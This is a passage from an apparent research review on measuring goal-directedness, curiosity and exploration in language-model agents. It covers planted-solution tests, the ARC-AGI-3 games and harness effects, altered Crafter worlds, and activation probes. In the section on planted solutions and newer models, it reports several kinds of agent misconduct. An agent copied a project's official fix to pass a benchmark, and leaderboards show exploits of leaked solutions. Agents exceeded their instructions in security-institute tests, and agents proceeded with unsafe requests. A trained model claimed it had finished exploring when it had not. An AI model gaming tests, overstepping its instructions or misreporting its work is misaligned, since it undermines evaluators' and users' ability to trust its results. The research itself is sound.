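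The other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the agent also had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they carried out a plan as well during the full task as in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built arrangements they were given almost perfectly but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their scores were lower.

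The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues found a similar order, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when they measured how many readings a model took or how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling. These results are harder to interpret because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, so a long series of readings can be a habit, like the lever-pressing of the overtrained rat.

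Encouragement had a moderate effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its measured ability would allow. They tested only one model on one task, so other models may be easier or harder to motivate.

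A long conversation can make a model perform worse, which might explain the unused ability. To check this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the combined task, so length isn't the whole explanation, although it did worsen Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance in some conditions. The logs also show that models nearly always understood that they should measure first and then compare arrangements.

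A conflicting goal is harder to rule out. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what its training rewarded. A score below 1 therefore shows that the model did not fully pursue the goal in the prompt, but it may have been pursuing another one. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they act, because those models often made up the environment's replies. There appears to be no published rerun on newer models.

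### Knowing and doing

Gemini 1.5 Pro showed what some researchers call the knowing-doing gap when it wrote that it should measure again but didn't. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures knowing and doing separately in problems where a model must learn which of several actions gives the most reward. The model calculates a value for each action, which combines the average reward so far with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It counts as knowing what to do if the values in its written reasoning are correct, and as doing it if it then picks the action with the highest value. A choice is called greedy if the model instead picks the best of the actions it has already tried. A greedy choice after a correct calculation means the model worked out that it should explore but didn't.

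Any such gap depends on the standard of comparison. If the ideal player knows facts that are hidden from the agent, the gap includes losses caused by information the agent couldn't have had. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) therefore compares agents with a reference policy that receives the same observations and draws the best statistical inferences from them. Everitt and colleagues instead build the model's own measurement errors into the ideal.

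Agents can also pursue a goal too readily. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-using agents on requests they should have questioned because the request was unsafe or couldn't work. On average, the agents showed an intention to go ahead in 80.8 per cent of cases. Two small models completed the undesirable action in only 21.1 and 17.7 per cent of cases, but this was mostly due to a lack of skill rather than caution, since they showed the intention in 84.4 and 88.8 per cent.

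### Solutions left in plain sight

An agent may also fail to use information it has come across. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting the complete solution to a task into the agent's environment, a method they call solution injection. They recorded separately whether the solution appeared in the agent's observations and whether the agent did anything with it. They call the missing quality environmental curiosity, which means recognising and investigating unexpected but relevant observations. This is less demanding than the curiosity Amayuelas and colleagues define, since the agent doesn't have to predict anything or choose actions for what it might learn.

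The researchers adapted three existing tests. Terminal-Bench has varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has faults in real software, and AppWorld has everyday errands in simulated apps. In the first two, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the agent could get the solution by calling a command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". Reading the file or calling the command counted as use. The table gives percentages of runs.

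| Test and model | Saw the solution | Used it | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 28.0 | 45.1 |
| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
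| SWE-Bench, Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | – | 42.2 |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| AppWorld, Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

The Command A in the table is a version that Engländer and colleagues trained further on command-line tasks. The AppWorld prompt told agents to call up the help text first, which explains why nearly all of them saw the command. In the other two tests, an agent could be counted as having seen the solution just because its file name appeared in a list.

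These are rates for single attempts, and each agent had ten attempts at every task. If it used the solution in $c$ of its $n$ attempts, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes at least one use is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For an agent that used the solution in four of ten attempts, this gives 40 per cent for one attempt and 83 per cent for three. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5 per cent of the tasks. So on most tasks the same model with the same prompt sometimes opened the file and sometimes ignored it, and a replay of one attempt could show either behaviour.

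### What changes the rate

On SWE-Bench, agents used the solution less often when they had a dedicated file editor as well as the command line. For gpt-oss-120b, use fell from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent in one scaffold and from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing out of habit before it has looked around. They also report that the settings that maximise curiosity give the best results on the original tests, which is true of their prompts but not of the editor. The editor reduced curiosity but improved performance, raising success on the original SWE-Bench from 5.8 to 50.8 per cent in the second scaffold.

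More reasoning raised use on Terminal-Bench from 11.1 per cent at the lowest setting to 37.1 per cent at the highest. In AppWorld, use by gpt-oss-120b did not exceed 0.5 per cent at any setting.

Prompts had a smaller effect. With the basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23.1 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29.3 per cent, and adding "Be curious" raised it to 30.1 per cent. Telling it to investigate every file it discovered raised it to 37.1 per cent. Engländer and colleagues used this last prompt for all their main Terminal-Bench results, so the agents in the table were explicitly told to open the file. gpt-oss-120b still didn't open it in more than half of the runs in which it saw the file, which is as much a failure to follow the prompt as a lack of curiosity.

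The SWE-Bench prompt may have had the opposite effect. It tells the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit the code, check the repair and consider unusual cases. An agent that follows these steps has no particular reason to open another file. The prompt could therefore explain some of the low use on SWE-Bench, and running the test without these steps would show how much.

The evidence is mixed on whether narrow training makes agents less likely to use a solution they find. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version solved more tasks at the first attempt (44.2 against 34.5 per cent) but used the planted solution less often (3.7 against 6.3 per cent). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version solved slightly more tasks, which suggests it tried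 a wider range of approaches. On SWE-Bench, however, a version trained only on software repair used the planted solution more often than the broadly trained one (21.5 against 14.8 per cent), though this comparison relies on one training run for each version.

For every version, Engländer and colleagues kept only the shortest successful example of each task, which may have taught the models not to take detours. They also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to what they find, including one in which files disappeared and returned partway through a task. None increased the use of solutions.

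### Whether agents avoid the solution as cheating

An agent might ignore a file called "solution.sh" because using it looks like cheating. Developers often try to train models not to exploit flaws in tests, so an agent that ignores the file might be behaving as they intended.

Engländer and colleagues also considered whether agents suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read what each agent wrote and did in the three turns after it saw a solution it never used. GLM-4.7 found no case in which the agent rejected the solution as suspicious. In every test, the most common result was that the agent didn't mention the solution in its reasoning. The share of such cases ranged from 50.0 per cent for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench to 99.6 per cent for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld.

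The categories GLM-4.7 used did not include one for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. An agent that wrote this would probably have been classed as preferring its own approach, a category that covered at most 4.9 per cent of cases for any model and test. But a model can also avoid a solution without writing down why. In 44.6 per cent of the Terminal-Bench cases where gpt-oss-120b did not use the solution, it mentioned the solution and carried on with its own plan.

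Tests with different file names provide better evidence. When Engländer and colleagues put the solution in "README.md", a name that doesn't suggest cheating and that agents routinely open, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5 per cent of runs, almost the same as before. On SWE-Bench, a file name containing an instruction to read it first also made little difference. An innocent name should have increased use if agents were avoiding the file because its name suggested cheating, so that explanation looks weak for Terminal-Bench. It remains more plausible for AppWorld, where use was close to zero and nobody tried a more innocent description of the command.

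Agents can use the solution when someone points it out. When gpt-oss-120b was told to find and run the file, it did so in 95.0 per cent of runs. When it was asked, at the moment of discovery, only whether anything it had seen might be relevant, use rose from 37.1 to 53.3 per cent. These results don't fully separate inattention from reluctance, because a request from the user both draws attention to the file and makes it seem permitted. The prompt "you may use anything you find" would test reluctance more directly, because it gives permission without asking for reflection or naming the file.

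Some agents on newer models look for answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent on Claude Opus 4.8 that had to repair a fault in a public software project. It downloaded the project's official copy, searched the history for the change that had fixed the fault, and copied the repaired files. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that four widely used agent tests expose their solutions through leaked project histories or web search, and that public leaderboards show evidence of such exploits. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond their instructions in UK AI Security Institute tests with internet access and with safety filters off.

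These cases make it unsafe to assume that agents in general avoid ready-made solutions. Engländer and colleagues argue that agents use their environment to fetch information they expect to find, and fail to revise their plans when they find something unexpected. The cases don't directly contradict this, because the Opus agent searched for a repair that it had good reason to think existed. Comparing it with the agents in the table would require running the planted-solution test on Opus 4.8. The models that Engländer and colleagues tested were much weaker than the strongest of 2026, and the large effect of extra reasoning suggests that stronger models might score quite differently.

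Following up every discovery would also have a downside. When Engländer and colleagues encrypted the solution and left a note explaining how to decrypt it, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 19.6 per cent of runs. Its success rate was 37.9 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent when no solution was planted.

### Exploring before the task

The agents in these experiments had a task from the start and may have overlooked things because they were focused on it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore first, in a procedure they call explore-then-act. An agent spends up to 100 steps in a text-based world without a task, then writes a summary of what it has learned. The scaffold adds this summary to the prompt of the agent that will do the task.

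Checkpoint coverage measures how much the agent explores. For each world, a program lists the places, the important objects and the actions that work on them, and coverage is the share of this list that the agent has come across. The program checks this by matching text, so no language model is needed to judge the agent's curiosity.

The agents had no task, but the prompt described a curious agent whose goal was to understand the environment fully through systematic exploration. Coverage therefore measures how well a model explores when told to, and doesn't show whether it would explore otherwise.

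In the table, the same small model, Qwen3-4B, always attempted the task, whichever model had explored. The figures are averages over three worlds: a household (ALFWorld), a simulated house and yard for science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). Without a summary, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 23.4 per cent of tasks.

| Model that explored | Steps taken | Coverage (per cent) | Change in task success (percentage points) |
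|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5 | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 62 | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 31 | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 9 | 12.6 | −1.2 |

Exploring first helped only when the model doing it explored well. The small models often repeated themselves or stopped early, and their summaries slightly reduced the success of the model that read them. Taking more steps did not reliably mean finding more, since LLaMA took far more steps than GPT-4.1 and found much less. Very short exploration also lowered success, as happened with summaries from two of Ye and colleagues' trained models after only ten steps in the household.

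Some of the gain from Claude's exploration may have other causes. Claude probably also writes clearer summaries, and it may have known these published games from its training text, although the prompt told it to report only what it had observed. Having another model summarise Claude's record of steps would help to separate the effect of its exploration from that of its writing.

The two models at the bottom of the table were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. This training made them much better at tasks but worse at exploring, which their task scores alone would not have shown. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 24.9 to 68.4 per cent, while its coverage fell from 22.2 to 12.6. In one bedroom, a model trained this way looked around once, reported that it had finished, and wrote in its summary that it still needed to explore.

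Ye and colleagues then mixed in training that rewarded coverage, with one exploration run for every five task runs. Exploring first now raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 70.9 to 73.1 per cent, whereas with task training alone it had lowered the rate from 68.4 to 67.4 per cent. The improvement is modest, and exploring first takes extra steps. The coverage reward also rewards the agent for covering items on the designers' list whether or not its predictions improve, so it doesn't make the agent curious in Schmidhuber's sense.

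The mixed training also changed how agents failed. Among failed runs, agents with only task training repeated an action 63.4 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error. With the mixed training, repetition fell to 24.9 per cent and recovery rose to 20.1 per cent. In one household, an agent with only task training had to cool a mug. It spent its last five steps trying to cool it in the fridge while standing somewhere else, and got the reply "Nothing happens" each time.

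Ye and colleagues also tested whether agents relied on fixed routines by altering the households in three ways. One version moved objects, another changed what an agent had to do before it could use something, for example by closing a container that was normally open, and a third added similar-looking objects as distractions. Agents with only task training did much worse in the altered households. Performance fell less for those with the mixed training, and least when they explored first. The test resembles moving the ladder halfway through a run, and the results suggest that much of the skill gained from task training was recalled routine. However, even the altered households contain familiar drawers and fridges, so an agent still has a rough guide to what to look for, which it lacks in games such as those of ARC-AGI-3.

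## Unfamiliar games without instructions

Even the altered households in Ye and colleagues' tests had drawers and fridges, which appear in models' training text. To make recall less useful, an experimenter can build a world after the model is trained, leave its objects unnamed, and withhold the rules and what counts as winning. An agent can't have memorised a solution to such a game, so if it wins, recall explains less of its success. Cloos and colleagues' island was also new to the models, but its agents could read instructions and names such as Spire.

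### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and prize competitions for AI systems, released 135 games of this kind in March 2026 under the name ARC-AGI-3. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Language models receive the grid as text. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

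ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols, but players don't get this description. The designers avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", and they keep the games' informal names secret because a name could hint at the goal. Players have to act to find out which cells block the way, which shapes are dangerous and what completes the level.

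An AI player's prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explains how to reply. The agent also sees which level it is on, so it can confirm when it has done the right thing. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers also tried to exclude luck and repetition. They rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed easier first levels. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Still, an agent can complete some levels without working out the goal. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It used a small network to learn which actions would change the picture, then explored as widely as it could, relying on chance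 to find a winning combination.

### Counting actions against people

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. Reasoning and tool calls are free. If $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the agent's number of actions, the scores for the level and the whole game are

$$S_l=\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad E=\frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l}$$

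A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The foundation caps a level's score at 115 per cent, and caps the game's score so that high efficiency on early levels can't make up for unfinished later ones. The final score is the average across all games.

Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Weighted by level number, these give a game score of $(1+0.5+0.75)/15$, or 15 per cent, although the agent completed three of the five levels. Official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, by which point completing the level would earn only about 4 per cent of its full score.

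Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so players who got stuck earlier don't count towards it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, so an agent that scores 100 per cent is doing much better than an average person.

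### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in six months

The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation does not publish. When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported its score as 0.25 per cent, because the foundation at first compared agents with the second-best of the ten human players and later switched to the median.

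Scores stayed low for a few months. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Alberto, lists 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with what it calls a Provider Adapter harness.

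With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that agents would still need more actions than people even after the agents could finish the games. It now finds that a strong model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once the model has worked out the mechanics.

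ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a separate setup called PRO-LONG. In tu93, Astra began with a program for finding its way through the maze, added another for the rules of combat, and then modelled the patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed. This meets the first of Amayuelas and colleagues' commitments for curiosity, which is to predict how the environment will respond. Checking the second would require knowing how the prediction errors changed during play, which ARC Prize doesn't report.

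### What the two harnesses supply

With the Standard harness, the agent carries forward only the notes it chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and uses compaction, as Codex does, to shorten long conversations. Neither contains any information about the games. The table shows Astra's percentage scores at different reasoning settings.

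| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Under the Standard harness, the model did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This is probably because the model reasons in its visible reply when it has no private reasoning, and the harness keeps that reply, but discards the brief private reasoning the model does at the low setting.

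OpenAI had found the same problem in July. After each action, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, and once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its earlier moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI concludes that such tests measure the model, settings and prompt together.

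TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also rightly points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures come from different harnesses. But the headline is wrong to dismiss the model's contribution. The adapter preserves the model's own thoughts, so its benefit depends on how useful those thoughts are. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's test and got only 38.3 per cent, on public games that the foundation describes as easier than the hidden ones. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol, so the model made a large difference as well as the scaffold.

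ARC Prize now reports both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them and the cost.

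The adapter result seems more informative about whether an agent can find and pursue a goal in an unfamiliar environment. The human testers could remember their goals between moves. If a scaffold deletes an agent's plan after every action, we can infer little from erratic play about whether the agent had a plan.

### Scaffolds that contain the answer

Other scaffolds supply much more than memory. The foundation built one that replays recorded human games, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 95.3 per cent on the public set. All of its behaviour is coded, so the score does not measure a model's ability. The foundation released it to show that public-set scores are poor evidence of general ability. Outside researchers can test only on the 25 public games, as *Schema* (2026) notes, so the same caution applies to most claims of near-perfect scores.

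Researchers at Duke University wrote a scaffold while they had access to three of the games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the scaffold and 97.1 per cent with it. In another game, it scored 0 either way. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and issue the right commands. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games but didn't help in the other.

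*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment that gives an idea of how much advance knowledge helps. An agent on GPT-5.6 completed all the public games and wrote manuals for them. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 37.33 per cent without help and 96.42 per cent with those manuals. The figures come from Agno, a company that sells tools for building agents, but the 59-point gap is so large that the manuals probably helped even if the figures are fairly inaccurate. Someone who saw only a replay of the second run could easily conclude that the smaller model had worked out 25 unfamiliar games by itself.

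### Pokémon, Minecraft and the value of a walkthrough

Models' training data includes many such manuals for famous games. In 2025, public streams began to show Claude and Gemini models playing Pokémon with varying amounts of help from scaffolds. By 2026, strong models needed less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a scaffold that supplied only images, and Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots.

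Pokémon FireRed takes many hours to finish, and an agent has to keep track of its position, its team and its next destination. Finishing the game is therefore evidence that an agent can pursue a goal over a long period. It is weak evidence that the agent worked out the goal or the rules, because published guides explain which opponents to beat, in what order, and where to find the items needed to progress.

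The same models did much worse on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20 per cent. The difference has causes other than walkthroughs. The official harness repeatedly deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Pokémon also lets a player wander and lose battles without ending the run, while ARC-AGI-3 squares the penalty for extra actions and stops slow players. A fairer comparison would use a version of FireRed with shuffled maps, items and type rules, but keep the original scaffold and action limit.

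OpenAI mentions a test that comes closer to this. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. That challenge can't have been in the training data, although guides to the first Slay the Spire probably were.

Minecraft raises the same difficulty, as Voyager's reliance on GPT-4's knowledge of the game showed. In October 2026, the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reported that four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon had killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in a little over 27 hours. They had no assigned roles or strategy and died 605 times. The agents showed impressive persistence towards a prompted goal, but the route to the dragon is very well documented.

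### Rules that contradict common sense

An experimenter can change the rules of a familiar world, instead of inventing a new one, so that common sense gives wrong answers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mars* with Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. In their altered worlds, mining stone may yield diamonds, a table may cost two diamonds, cows may attack, and lava may be safe to walk on. They checked that a player could still complete all 22 achievements in every world. The prompt lists these achievements, so the agent has to discover the rules but not its goals.

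Tang and colleagues compared several agents that run on GPT-4 with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that starts with no knowledge of cows or stone. One of the GPT-4 agents, Skill Library, simplifies Voyager and a similar system. Another is ReAct, which Voyager's designers also used for comparison. A third writes down the rules it infers. The table shows the average reward, which is 1 for each achievement plus or minus small amounts for changes in health.

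| World | DreamerV3 | ReAct | Skill Library | Agent that writes down rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Crafter | 11.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Altered terrain | 9.3 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Altered recipes and resources | 8.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Altered survival rules, recipes and resources | 9.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All of these altered | 5.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

Voyager's designers never ran this kind of test on their agent. When Tang and colleagues changed the recipes and resources, Skill Library lost about four fifths of its reward. They suggest that Skill Library's multi-step plans adapt less easily than ReAct's step-by-step reasoning, and that it has little record of why plans failed because it stores only successful sequences.

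The fourth row is the most informative. DreamerV3 lost only 17 per cent of its reward in this world, so an agent that knows nothing in advance can learn it almost as well as the original. ReAct lost 81 per cent, possibly because common sense misled it. Less practice may also have contributed, since DreamerV3 trained for a million steps in each world, while ReAct could see only its recent history.

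Tang and colleagues then gave ReAct the rules. In original Crafter, its reward rose only from 7.7 to 7.9, which suggests that GPT-4 already knew most of what it needed. In the altered world of the fourth row, the reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9. Much of the loss therefore came from the agent's failure to discover the rules, but some remained even when it could read them. The agent that wrote down its own rules found only about 28 per cent of the true ones.

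These results are dated, since they come from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. The closest evidence for newer models comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On another puzzle, which combined its rules in a more unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

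Stating the rules before acting is a sign of recall, even if it also looks like brilliant insight, because a player who hasn't yet done anything can only guess hidden rules from experience of similar puzzles. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of this genre, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. The ARC-AGI-3 format was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5, and probably before Astra was developed, so the training of both may have included similar games.

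The foundation's earlier tests provide a precedent. While solving one of the puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in the grid, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles.

An agent is unlikely to recall the whole solution to a hidden game, so such recall is a poor explanation of Astra's results on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. An agent may still use skills learned from similar games, as may the human testers, many of whom will have played video games before. But even an agent with a lot of practice on similar puzzles has to find out what the shapes in a new game do.

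### Inferring a goal and forming one

*ARC-AGI-3* overstates the agent's freedom when it lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and describes it as choosing a target based partly on the agent's "own intrinsic drive". The designer chose the winning condition, the prompt told the agent to win, and the level number shows when it has succeeded. Working out the winning condition is difficult, but the agent has no choice of goal. Two good players of tu93 should end up pursuing the same thing, whereas thirteen copies of the same agent on the island took up different activities.

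The scoring also gives no credit for exploration that isn't needed to win. A player that spends thirty actions finding out what a harmless object does gets a lower score. OpenAI notes that models don't know how the test scores them, so this probably doesn't discourage them from exploring. But a high score doesn't show whether an agent would investigate anything that didn't help it win.

ARC Prize points out that the games have closed-ended goals, and says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation. A simple variation that would help is to keep the grids and their mechanics but remove the winning condition, the level number and the sentence about winning. The world would then have no persona, suggestive names or task, so any lasting project would be hard to attribute to the prompt. The agent might still assume that a grid with controls must be a puzzle and keep looking for a way to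 win, in which case the goal would have come from its training.

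## Evidence from inside the agent on plans and understanding

Apart from the edits to memory files on the island, nearly all the evidence so far comes from watching what agents do. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is intelligent. In his view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because they process information differently.

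### The giant look-up table

Block's example is a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its builders have listed every possible conversation up to a certain length and stored a sensible reply for each point in each one. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It answers questions as an intelligent person would, though it only searches a list. Block makes a similar point about bodily movement in a later essay, in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015). The same motions could be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause.

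An agent in a virtual world could work like Block's machine, by looking up each action in a table. A short list of actions would be enough to reproduce a single replay, but it would fail as soon as someone moved the ladder. A complete table would also have entries for every position of the ladder, so no behavioural test short enough for the table to cover could reveal that the agent was using one.

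*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Internal evidence is useful to researchers even if this dispute isn't settled, because they only ever see a finite sample of an agent's behaviour, and many different mechanisms could produce the same sample.

The giant table in Block's argument is too large for any language model to store. If an agent can receive any of ten observations at each step, a table that covers eighty steps needs $10^{80}$ rows, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent without a plan would more realistically follow a rule of thumb, such as "head for the goal and turn at walls", perhaps combined with fragments recalled from training. Such a rule takes up almost no space and works in many mazes.

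In this section, an agent understands something about its world if it has a model of it that predicts correctly when conditions change. To understand a locked door, for example, an agent must be able to predict that the door will stay shut if someone throws the key into a lake, not just know where the door is. The distinction matters because researchers use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, among others.

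### An agent in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent's behaviour and internal activations in the same task. The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. At every step, its prompt contained the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, the agent and the goal, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Because the prompt supplied the goal, the experiment could only show how the agent pursued it.

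The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from empty rooms to dense mazes. A search algorithm worked out the best moves, which were compared with the agent's. The agent chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in empty rooms, but chose a best move 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which changed the moves required but not the difficulty. They found no significant change in performance across 300 pairs of grids, so the agent was not relying on a preference for one direction or on memorised routes. But an agent following a rule of thumb such as "reduce the distance to the goal" would do just as well on the changed grids.

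In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. This shows that it can carry out an intermediate goal, but not that it worked one out for itself, because it was told in the prompt that it had to get the key before opening the door.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The prompt may also be a cause, since the published instructions for these grids stress picking up the key. Deleting that passage from the prompt for grids without a door would help to show whether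 the behaviour comes from the training text or the prompt.

### Reading a map from the activations

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from these activations. Arghal and colleagues recorded the activations at formatting markers just before the model started to reason and just before it gave its answer. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a cell's coordinates, whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They then ran the probe on every cell to produce a map.

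The probe classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly, but that figure is hard to judge on its own because most cells are either walls or open space, so guesses will often be right. Its single-cell predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal are more informative. They missed by fewer than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. Always guessing the centre of such a grid would miss by about six and a half steps, if positions were spread evenly over the 13 by 13 cells inside the outer wall. The activations therefore contain a rough map, with good information about the goal and much less about the walls.

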